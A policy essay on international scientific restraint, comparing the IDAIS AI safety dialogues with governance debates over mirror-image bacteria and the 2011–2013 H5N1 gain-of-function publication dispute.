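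In Beijing the group said that no system should be able to carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously. Two years later it described frontier systems that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system, and asked mainly for controls on who could use them. Such controls are more practical than the limit proposed in Beijing, but weaker.

The new subject probably makes agreement easier. In the two-laboratory model, agreement is difficult because one side can gain by going ahead alone, but neither the United States nor China gains when a criminal group can shut down a power grid. The statement could therefore name the two countries as having a particular responsibility to coordinate, which the Ditchley, Beijing and Venice texts had not done. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua, which have run a separate security dialogue since 2019, considered the same kind of cooperation in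 Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. However, the London text largely omits the two governments' own use of AI for cyberattacks. The organisers of Asilomar similarly made agreement easier by excluding military uses.

### Which AI developers signed

People from companies that build frontier AI signed at three of the first four IDAIS meetings. The exception was Ditchley, where no signer was listed as working for one. In Beijing the signers included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in Venice. Bowman signed again in Shanghai, as did Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun.

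No current employee of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek or Alibaba appears on any of the four lists. xAI appears only through an outside adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. The lists may be slightly incomplete, since the Venice list leaves out Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped convene the meeting.

The Chinese developers sent more senior people. Zhipu's signers included its chief executive, Zhang Peng, while the only signer from a Western developer was a member of its technical staff. The same pattern appeared in October 2025, when a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found that Zhang had signed, along with six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind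 and four of OpenAI, but no leaders of those three companies. One possible explanation is that a company behind the frontier gives up less by endorsing a limit on frontier development.

Chinese participation grew after the first meeting. Judging by their listed affiliations, four of the 19 signers at Ditchley worked in China, compared with 13 of 24 at the Beijing meeting and 15 of 32 at the Shanghai meeting.

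### Agreeing on research or evidence instead

An organiser could also seek agreement on research priorities, which is easier than agreeing on a limit. In April 2025, Singapore's government brought researchers together to agree on which AI safety research was most needed. According to Euronews (2025), representatives of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic attended, along with leaders from 11 countries, including the United States and China. The resulting Singapore Consensus divided the research into assessing AI systems, making them trustworthy and controlling them. After a second meeting in May 2026, the organisers published a new edition, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It is meant to steer public and private money into safety research so that the field keeps up with AI capabilities.

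The large Western developers came to Singapore but have mostly stayed away from IDAIS. The neutral host may have helped, but the request was also much easier to accept. A company can endorse more research on controlling AI and keep training its next model. The Singapore Consensus can therefore bring rivals together and produce tools that a later agreement will need. Participants cannot breach it, so it gives little indication of whether they would hold back when that meant giving something up.

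The International AI Safety Report is intended to build agreement on evidence. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned the report, which Bengio chairs. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content. The report describes what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations because they are outside its scope, according to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

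Leaving out recommendations lets people who disagree about policy put their names to the same findings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Yao, Zhang, Russell and Zeng Yi, an AI ethicist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, among its authors. Whether restraint can hold depends partly on how much danger governments perceive, and a report with government nominees on its panel is harder for them to dismiss than a scientists' petition. The report does have national ties, however, since the British government owns the text of the 2025 update and houses the secretariat, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

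Of these three designs, only IDAIS has tried to specify what nobody should build. The other two have wider participation, probably because participants agree to less. An organiser who wants a limit will need something like IDAIS, but should use the report's evidence to explain why the limit is necessary and Singapore's research agenda to work out how to test for a breach.

### Objections and replies

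The most damaging criticism of IDAIS is that its signers do not control the laboratories. Bengio, Yao and Russell cannot stop a training run at OpenAI or DeepSeek. The biologists of 1974 did not run every laboratory either, but many of them did the disputed work themselves, and the NIH funded much of the rest. University scientists lack that control over companies that fund their own research.

IDAIS's defenders can argue that its statements are meant mainly for governments. Ya-Qin Zhang said in 2024 that many governments, including China's, had used them as a reference for policy and regulation, but he is one of IDAIS's founders and gave no example. IDAIS has also had more access to Chinese officials than to American ones. The organisers describe meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but mention no serving American official at any of the five dialogues. An agreement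 that reaches only one of the two governments would leave the trust dilemma unsolved on the other side.

Chinese participants may also need their government's formal or tacit approval. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether they have it, but several signers work close to the state. Two who signed in Shanghai came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. Institutions behind IDAIS's Chinese meetings, including BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also helped launch the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025. AIIG, a governance institute at Tsinghua University, describes the association as "representing China" in exchanges with foreign safety institutes. Concordia AI reports that a Chinese planning official said publicly in July 2025 that the association's founders had set it up with government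 support.

A scientist's closeness to the state makes their signature weaker evidence of what they privately believe, though it may be better evidence of what Beijing is willing to discuss. That closeness also gives scientists access to powerful officials. Around the time of the Shanghai dialogue, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had joined IDAIS in Beijing, met Shanghai's party secretary, a member of the Politburo. None of this shows what the state is doing in secret. The American scientists who discussed biological weapons in Moscow in 1986 also had distinguished and apparently sincere hosts, yet the Soviet Union was secretly running a biological weapons program at the time.

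The charge that the same few people keep meeting is only partly fair. Of the 58 people who signed at least one of the first four statements, 30 signed only one. Six signed all four: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two people involved in running the series, Heide and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. But newcomers became scarcer, and in Shanghai 21 of the 32 signers had signed an earlier statement.

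Some of them also meet elsewhere. Yao and Zeng both signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which concerns AI and the life sciences. Zeng co-chairs an international research network with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, another IDAIS signer. Several more are among the members and advisers listed in AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025).

Repeated contact is part of the purpose, since people who expect to meet again have more reason to keep their word. The greater weakness is the absence of people who doubt the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has long dismissed fears that AI threatens human survival and is on none of the four lists. When people who were already worried agree, an organiser learns little about whether the rest of the field would comply.

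Broad wording can also hide disagreement. The website Futurism found that the Venice statement proposed many remedies but was relatively vague about the exact risks. A more specific problem is that the English and Chinese texts of some statements differ. The Ditchley statement says in English that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, but the Chinese says that it will. The London statement says in English that trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, while the official Chinese translation says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

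Those are probably translation slips. Another difference could matter in a dispute. The English text of the London statement counts individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities as non-state actors. The Chinese text defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private company that hacks on a government's orders could fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one. Negotiators of a binding agreement would need to catch such a difference before signing.

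Participants in a 2025 dialogue in Athens were more open about their disagreements. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists the dialogue's red-line proposals in seven areas, including lethal autonomous weapons, and states that they attracted notable support without full consensus. This approach let participants include a military subject that the Beijing red lines avoid, and it shows later negotiators where the difficulties lie. But a list of widely supported proposals puts less pressure on a government than a text signed by both Chinese and Western scientists.

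Vague terms are acceptable in a first agreement if the same group then defines them. IDAIS has only partly done this. The Venice participants proposed thresholds without setting any, and those in Shanghai asked others to establish verifiable red lines. Two years after Beijing, the London statement still left it to governments and developers to decide how capable a model must be before its release is delayed.

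## Drawing the line before the capability exists: mirror life

Biologists who fear mirror bacteria began by proposing that nobody build them, a simpler limit than the one AI scientists began with. These hypothetical bacteria would be made of molecules that are mirror images of those in all known life. No laboratory can make them yet, and the best-known scientists who hoped to do so have given up the goal. Researchers still disagree about how close their work should come to creating a living mirror organism.

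### Why handedness matters

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed units. Chemists can make the opposite forms, including whole mirror proteins. These molecules are not alive and cannot multiply. The body's enzymes do not easily break them down, so drugs made from them could last longer.

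A mirror bacterium would be far more dangerous because living things recognise each other largely by molecular shape. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) recounts how Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind after looking at the earlier steps of an immune response. The cells that detect and capture invaders use chiral receptors, so they might miss a mirror bacterium and never trigger antibody production. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, a warning by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2024, also cites experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies.

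Mirror bacteria might also escape what keeps ordinary bacteria in check outside the body. The viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect them, and many microscopic predators might be unable to digest them. Much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness, but some simple nutrients have no handedness and could still feed them. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out mirror bacteria spreading like an invasive species and killing a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people. They are not predicting this, but few other experiments have a worst case nearly as bad.

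The 1975 Asilomar conference matched containment to risk. Adamala and colleagues think no containment would be adequate for mirror bacteria. A designer could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but an accident or evolution might defeat this safeguard, and other people could build the bacterium without it. Drugs and resistant crops would protect only a fraction of what was at risk. But evolution cannot produce a mirror organism from existing life, because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once. The danger can come only from a laboratory, so restraint among researchers could in principle eliminate it.

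### How a goal became a taboo

Chemists reported the first mirror protein in 1992, and others at Purdue University soon pointed out that a mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life. Such an organism seemed so far off that hardly anyone pursued the point. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days in northern Virginia thinking up bold projects for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and mirror bacteria became a favourite. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who builds synthetic cells, told Ornes that everybody there thought the idea was cool. He also recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was there.

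The NSF then funded a team to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) puts the grant at $4 million, while *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (Asimov Press) puts it at $3 million. Public funders in China, Germany and the European Union also supported mirror biology.

The serious doubts came from outside the field. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to work on biosecurity, including mirror life. Over dinner in February 2022, Esvelt described his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find something he had missed. Relman found nothing, and then took the argument to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, hoping they would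 find a flaw, but they did not find one either.

By late 2023 this had grown into an organised review. Its members treated the danger as a hypothesis and tried to refute it. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the NSF grant, joined the review and came to believe the risk was real. She told Ornes she was embarrassed not to have raised it first. Glass said he started to feel ill as he realised where two decades of his own work might lead.

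Nearly three years passed between that dinner and the warning in *Science*. Working privately gave people time to change their minds before they took a public position. It also let a self-selected group frame the question for everyone else, much as the organisers of Asilomar had done. To avoid surprising governments, the group's members briefed the White House, the United Nations, and the British and Singaporean governments, but by Glass's account they reached the Chinese government only indirectly.

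The warning had 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates, and came with a 299-page technical report. The three authors who worked in China were Chenli Liu at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shenzhen, Weiwen Zhang at Tianjin University, and Xinguang Zhu at the Academy's plant science centre in Shanghai. A fourth author, James Tiedje of Michigan State University, had a second post at a Chinese university. None of the 38 listed a Russian institution. The group named a Chinese precedent, the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, as an inspiration for its proposal.

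The former proponents gave up a distant ambition and kept most of their daily work. Adamala and Michael Kay, a biochemist at the University of Utah, had both hoped to help create mirror life. But they and their coauthors recommended no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for research and medicine, and said that most work on synthetic cells should continue. One coauthor, Sebastian Oehm, co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins. The former proponents had more to gain than most from creating mirror life, so their change of mind carries more weight than a warning from lifelong critics would, even though a cynic could say that they opposed only work they could not yet do.

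### From a warning to a norm

In February 2025, fifty years after the original conference, a meeting called the Spirit of Asilomar gave the proposal its first wide support. Two people who co-wrote the warning report in Think Global Health that they and nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an entreaty that nobody create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. This wording puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the organism. Unlike most moratoriums, it doesn't lapse on a set date. Some of the signers worked in the field they were restricting, whereas the AI scientists who signed the Beijing red lines mostly did not run the companies concerned.

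The next large meeting was at the Institut Pasteur in Paris on 12 and 13 June 2025 (*Paris Conference on Risks from Mirror Life*, 2025). According to the institute, Margaret Buckingham, who chairs its ethics committee, concluded that nobody should pursue research to create mirror life. The discussion moved to Manchester in September. By then the main subject was where to draw red lines, and Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman wrote in October that these were "not yet clear" (*Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, 2025). A meeting in Singapore was planned for early 2026, according to slides published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, but it slipped to the autumn.

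Some meetings began from the view that the organism was off limits, but one held by Arizona State University and the University of Nevada, Reno, with more than 125 people, did not. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that participants set aside whether such work should ever occur and discussed how governance could develop alongside the science.

Many of these discussions share a funder, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which scientists who wrote the warning helped to set up. The fund holds its own meetings and pays for some held by others. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, which also funded Esvelt's early work. The shared funding doesn't make the conclusions wrong, but agreement from bodies outside this network is worth more than another meeting within it.

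Three such bodies have broadly agreed with the warning. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the 2024 analysis and supported its key findings, according to Cuéllar and colleagues, one of whom, Relman, also co-wrote the warning. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. On 9 March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board published *Mirror Life*, a brief calling for international safeguards well before the organism becomes possible. *Mirror Life* also proposed a dedicated global forum to define red lines.

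None of these recommendations binds a laboratory. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium. He proposes starting with a halt only to research that leads directly to mirror life, a step he regards as uncontroversial.

### What Chinese and Russian scientists have said

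The best-known Chinese dissenter is Ting Zhu (not the Xinguang Zhu who signed the warning), a molecular biologist at Westlake University whose laboratory makes mirror molecules. He told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science" and that people must distinguish them from mirror-image molecular biology. He and others think it is premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research. He would prefer general guidelines for all synthetic molecules and organisms with unnatural components, since mirror molecules are only one of the kinds that might harm health. In September 2025 he made his case in a *Nature* commentary on whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop (listed in the blog post *Mirror Life*, 2025).

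Zhu and the three authors in China agree more than the dispute suggests, since all of them wanted research on mirror molecules to continue. They disagree about the stages between a molecule and a cell, and American scientists are divided over the same stages. A norm between rival states has better prospects when scientists within each country disagree than when the two countries take opposing sides.

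Other Chinese experts are helping to write policy. The members listed in the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* include the virologist George Gao, Weiwen Zhang, two other biomedical researchers from mainland China, and Li Fujian of China Foreign Affairs University, which trains diplomats. All of them serve in a personal capacity, so their membership shows that they are willing to work on preventing mirror life but does not commit their institutions or Beijing.

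Evidence from Russia is much thinner. In October 2026 the state news agency RIA Novosti published *Слишком опасно. Ученые бьют тревогу из-за новой формы жизни* ("Too dangerous. Scientists sound the alarm over a new form of life") (Andreev, 2026), which reported the view of a dissenter named Shmakov that a total ban on developing mirror life would only do harm. The article also described possible benefits. Mirror cells might make mirror proteins more cheaply, or live inside a patient and release a drug where it was needed. One dissenter in one article doesn't show what Russian biologists in general think. The Carnegie group also includes no Russian institution, which is a serious gap given how the Soviet Union treated the last international ban on dangerous biology.

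Andreev also wrote that some research groups are now working to create mirror life, and gave Chinese work on mirror enzymes as an example of the first steps. The scientists who wrote the warning count those enzymes as permitted chemistry, so they know of no group trying to create mirror life. Until scientists agree on where the line is, an official in Moscow who accepted Andreev's description would think that China was already breaking the norm, while one who accepted the warning's definition would see no breach.

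### Where the line could fall

Researchers have discussed several places to stop. The table runs from the finished organism back to the chemistry that laboratories already do.

| What would be off limits | Case for stopping there | Case against stopping there |
|---|---|---|
| Any project that aims to create a mirror organism | It costs almost nothing, and few scientists object | A laboratory can do much the same work while declaring another aim |
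| A mirror genome, or a full set of mirror proteins | It leaves useful molecules alone, and suppliers could notice large orders | It may leave too little margin if someone crosses it |
| A mirror ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins | It stops work well short of a living cell | It might block a cheaper way to make drugs |
| Mirror molecules in general | It leaves the widest margin | It would end promising medical research that carries little risk |

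Adamala and colleagues recommended the first two limits in 2024. They also suggested monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA and RNA, and said governments should consider further laws. They did not put the ribosome on their list, and it has since become the main point of dispute.

A ribosome assembles proteins by following genetic instructions. It consists of more than 50 proteins and several lengths of RNA, intricately folded together. Oehm told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*) that nobody can yet make a synthetic ribosome, mirror or ordinary, that works well enough for a cell. Adamala regards the mirror ribosome as the natural place to draw the line, because she thinks getting from there to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu sees a fundamental gap between the ribosome and an organism, and wants the ribosome because it could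 produce useful proteins and peptides more efficiently than chemical methods.

Oehm's argument for caution applies to red lines generally. If a line sits just before the final bad outcome, even a small breach would leave the world at risk, so he would draw it far enough back to allow for a mistake while permitting most of the useful work. The AI scientists who met in Venice used similar reasoning when they proposed early-warning thresholds below their red lines.

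Fady would prefer that nobody make a mirror ribosome, but as a compromise he could accept one for manufacturing outside cells if nobody ever put it into a living or synthetic cell. This would preserve most of the medical benefit. However, it would replace a limit on making the ribosome with a promise about how it is used, and the people who make that promise cannot bind everyone who later reads their methods.

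On balance, a temporary halt to work on mirror ribosomes looks sensible. Chemists can already make mirror proteins by other means, so the drugs would arrive later and cost more, but patients would not lose the whole class. A halt also gives up the least while the capability does not yet exist. A fixed review date would answer part of Zhu's objection, because researchers could lift the halt if new evidence showed that the danger was smaller than feared. Without one, Zhu would be right to worry that a speculative fear might block medicine indefinitely.

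The limit on genomes is measurable, which is a practical advantage. BBC Science Focus describes a proposal under which companies could sell mirror DNA containing a few genes but not a large part of a genome. A supplier could apply that rule without judging anyone's intentions. Attendees at a National Academies workshop also called for more precise terms and suggested that mapping the precursor technologies to mirror life might help identify clear lines. Because a numerical limit can become outdated as methods change, Adamala and colleagues recommend regular reviews.

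### Whether the danger is overstated

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the evidence that mirror bacteria would evade immune systems is weak. He told BBC Science Focus that short mirror peptides have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He argues that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others fairly easily. He expects mirror organisms to be a much smaller threat than drug-resistant germs. Other critics note that some sugars on cell surfaces already occur in both forms and immune systems can recognise both.

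These objections weaken the claim that the body would be defenceless, but they do less to answer the ecological worry, since drugs that cure patients would not protect forests. The evidence so far supports the pessimists on antibiotics. According to Ireland, computer simulations by Fady and a colleague suggest that few existing ones would work. Evidence on immune evasion is less certain. Fady's centre is offering grants for experiments that could settle such questions using only mirror molecules, without making a mirror bacterium or anything close to one.

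Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that the organism will arrive soon or that it would be a threat. He told Ornes that it was about number 382 on his list of dangers to humanity, though he supports further study and debate. Esvelt responds to such doubts by arguing that a small fraction of the economy is not worth a risk of losing the entire future.

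On its own, Esvelt's argument would rule out too much. Someone can imagine a catastrophic end to many kinds of research, and a tiny chance of losing everything would then forbid all of them. The argument is more persuasive for mirror bacteria because society would give up very little by not building them, even if Perrin and Ellington are right. Their clearest use is to manufacture mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways. The same reasoning gives weaker support to a ban on mirror ribosomes, and none to a ban on mirror molecules.

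### Why compliance is cheap so far

Most of the six conditions for judging whether restraint can hold have favored the norm so far. In the two-laboratory model, suppose that going ahead alone is worth 1 instead of 3, because the prize is small, and that joining a rival who has gone ahead is worth nothing, because a second mirror bacterium would help nobody. If *p* is the chance that the other laboratory holds back, going ahead is worth *p* and holding back is worth 4*p*, so restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above zero. A mirror ribosome could have commercial value, so the model's original numbers may fit it better. In that case, each laboratory would need to be more than two-thirds confident that the other would hold back, and moving the line back to cover mirror ribosomes would make the world safer but compliance harder.

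Scientists are also less tempted to create mirror life because most estimates put it 10 to 30 years away, which is longer than a normal grant lasts and would take up most of a scientist's remaining career. Cuéllar and colleagues think a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might shorten this, perhaps with help from AI. The 2019 NSF grant was less than 1% of the lower figure. A laboratory could not hide a $500 million project in its ordinary budget, and only a government, a large company or a very rich donor could pay for it.

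Funding is therefore the most useful place to apply control. Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not support research aimed at creating mirror life. Public funders matter more because they paid for the earlier projects. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse, and a US policy of July 2026 covers mirror organisms. Cuéllar and colleagues warn that pledges will work only if the largest funders join, since researchers could otherwise take a rejected proposal elsewhere. A pledge from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which has funded major projects in mirror biology, would strengthen the norm more than several from American charities.

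The record so far is therefore poor evidence that the restraint will hold. Two scientists behind the warning wrote in 2025 that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped, but nobody could have finished the organism by then anyway. A state that wanted it could also sign every statement today and continue building the permitted parts. Restraint will be tested when the cost falls, and the UN board expects continued progress to put the organism within reach of more actors. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the warning, thinks the danger is closer than that. Quoted in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, he said that "somebody who is sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work.

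### Signs that the norm is failing

The clearest sign that the norm was weakening would be a major funder paying for a project that openly aims to build a mirror cell. A less obvious sign would be a change in how people justify the work. Glass told Noema that he could imagine a drug company promising that its mirror life would be completely safe because it would be contained. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" has already rejected that argument, so if regulators or journals began to accept it, the norm would be weakening even before anyone had built a mirror cell.

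The line is more likely to erode gradually than to be challenged openly. Oehm says that "some of the key potential lines are being eroded right now" while scientists are still discussing them. If a laboratory produced a working mirror ribosome before its colleagues had agreed whether to allow one, it would have broken no agreement, but the most cautious option would be gone. Large orders for mirror DNA that no drug project could explain would be another warning sign, provided that suppliers kept records and somebody compared them.

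If a leading mirror biology group suddenly stopped publishing, others should ask why, because silence could matter here too, as it did with fission. Sana Zakaria, who studies emerging technologies at RAND Europe, wants experts to agree in advance on which signs to look for and who is responsible for it. She told Ireland that many of the people she consulted had thought self-regulation might be enough, but after she took them through plausible scenarios, many found the current rules insufficient.

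Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. Such a test may eventually help expose a secret programme or a leak, but it would find the organism only after someone had made it.

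## Restricting publication and funding: the H5N1 influenza dispute

Biologists began arguing about mirror bacteria years before anyone could make one. In the influenza dispute, two laboratories had already finished their experiments and were trying to publish them by the time people outside the field asked whether such work was too dangerous.

In 2011 two laboratories altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one group, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo, led the other. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but nearly all of them had caught it from birds. Before these experiments, nobody knew whether the virus could adapt to spread between mammals.

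Biologists call this gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed part of it makes pathogens more dangerous. It is also dual-use research, meaning that its results can be used for good or harm. They might help a health official spot a threatening strain in poultry or help someone else build such a strain.

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. By one account, he told the audience that his team had "mutated the hell out of H5N1". According to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, the speech drew the attention of counter-terrorism officials in Europe and America. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

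The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government on the misuse of biology, reviewed both manuscripts that autumn. In December it recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The recommendation was not binding, but the editors were willing to comply if the government found a way to get the missing details to scientists who needed them.

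### A 60-day halt that lasted a year

On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium in a letter to both journals. In the *Science* version, *Pause on avian flu transmission research*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2012) promised to do nothing that led to H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals and not to experiment with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. They did not offer to delay the two papers.

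The organisers modelled the halt partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium. Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, had encouraged the halt. Fouchier admitted that he and his colleagues worried that governments would step in. "It's a pity that it has come to this," he said, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota that runs its own news service. Its director, Michael Osterholm, sat on the NSABB and warned at the time that 60 days was too short to agree on an international plan.

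He was right. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) convened 22 experts, including both lead researchers, their American funder and editors from the two journals. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that they extended the halt without setting a new end date, so that authorities could review laboratory safety. The group also favoured publishing both papers in full later. Neither Keim nor Anthony Fauci, who directed the part of the NIH that had paid for both studies, supported full publication.

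By October the three scientists who had started the halt wanted to end it. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, argued that it was unreasonable to wait until every country had decided on safety conditions. Forty researchers declared the halt over on 23 January 2013, after 369 days, about six times as long as they had first announced. They said work should resume only in countries that had settled their rules. Their list of countries that seemed ready included the Netherlands and China but not the United States or Japan.

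Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. In an editorial, *Nature* also regretted the lack of an independent assessment, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). The criticism is fair, because the people whose work was on hold decided for themselves when the conditions for resuming had been met. The biologists at Asilomar had done the same, but they at least agreed on a common scale of containment before restarting, while the flu researchers left containment levels to each government. Canada required the highest level for such viruses, and the Netherlands allowed work one level lower.

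### Why redaction failed

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts, and reversed itself. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. On Fouchier's paper, it voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections. The board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides' reasoning.

| Question | Majority of 12 | Minority of 6 |
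|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse Fouchier's paper? | No, since the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | Yes, since some of them seemed to spread and to be as harmful as the original strain |
| Would publishing help public health? | It might improve surveillance and vaccine planning | Probably not soon, since viruses in nature may evolve differently |

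The two sides disagreed about a factual question, how dangerous the virus was. The editor of *Science* wanted the revised paper to make clear that the virus had killed only ferrets that researchers had infected directly with very high doses, not those that caught it through the air. Eighteen experts had read the same manuscript, questioned its authors and been offered a classified briefing, and they still could not agree. A rule that depends on that judgement will divide experts in the same way each time.

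Redaction also had an unsolved practical problem, because someone would have had to decide which scientists in which countries should receive the missing details, send them securely and stop recipients from passing them on. The WHO group agreed unanimously that this could not be done quickly. Even the NSABB members who still wanted to withhold Fouchier's methods acknowledged that no system for doing this existed.

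Deciding who deserved access was also a diplomatic matter. The two teams had obtained their viruses from Indonesia and Vietnam, whose health officials had an obvious claim to see the results. The majority worried that an American panel's proposal to withhold details would damage the cooperation on which flu surveillance depends. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP that the WHO's wish to protect its fragile virus-sharing agreement probably swayed its meeting against restrictions.

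By then there was also less to keep secret. Fouchier had described his work in Malta months earlier, and both teams had used well-known techniques. The most useful fact for an imitator was that H5N1 could adapt to mammals at all, and the board had wanted that published from the start. Withholding the methods would have slowed a skilled laboratory but probably not stopped it. American physicists in 1940 had an easier task, because their committee intercepted fission papers before publication.

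The board sensibly concluded that reviewers should look for such problems early in a project rather than wait for a finished manuscript. That was a reason to control grants instead of journals.

### The Dutch export licence

In March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that Fouchier still needed an export permit to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012). Dutch officials had no law for blocking a scientific paper, so they used European rules against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

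Those rules exempt fundamental research, and Fouchier argued that his was fundamental. Koos van der Bruggen, who had helped write a Dutch biosecurity code of conduct, pointed out to The Trench that Fouchier had elsewhere defended the same work by citing its practical uses against bird flu. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012) reports that in April Fouchier said he would submit the paper without a licence. He risked up to six years in prison. But he then applied for one under protest, and the government granted it within days. Kawaoka's paper appeared in early May and Fouchier's about seven weeks later.

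Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court on principle. A district court sided with the government in September 2013. In the summer of 2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling because Erasmus already had its licence and so had nothing to sue over. The appeal judges did not decide whether the research was fundamental or whether the state could demand a licence for a paper. Van der Bruggen thought most people assumed that the requirement still applied.

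The licence was a clumsy way to control the research, since it came after Fouchier had presented his findings to an international audience. The European Society for Virology (ESV, 2015) noted that it was unclear whether he could have published in a European journal, which anyone in the world could then have read. But the case shows that scientists in one country cannot settle a publication dispute on behalf of another. The Dutch government could still have blocked the paper after the American health secretary had accepted its publication.

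The dispute also shows how little a general code of conduct can do. Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code and, according to van der Bruggen, used it when starting the H5N1 project and believed he was complying with it. Under the code, scientists were expected to think about misuse, but it didn't specify which experiments to avoid. The 2012 halt applied to a specific virus and a specific property, so any virologist could tell what it covered.

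### Why researchers kept the halt

No breach of the halt is known. As with recombinant DNA, nobody was checking, but there are good reasons to believe that researchers complied.

H5N1 transmission studies need secure animal laboratories, and only a handful of countries had groups doing this work. The leaders of both disputed projects had signed the letter. American agencies that funded or carried out such research also promised to observe the halt, and the United States was the largest funder of influenza research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume*. A laboratory that continued the studies would have risked losing future grants as well as damaging its reputation.

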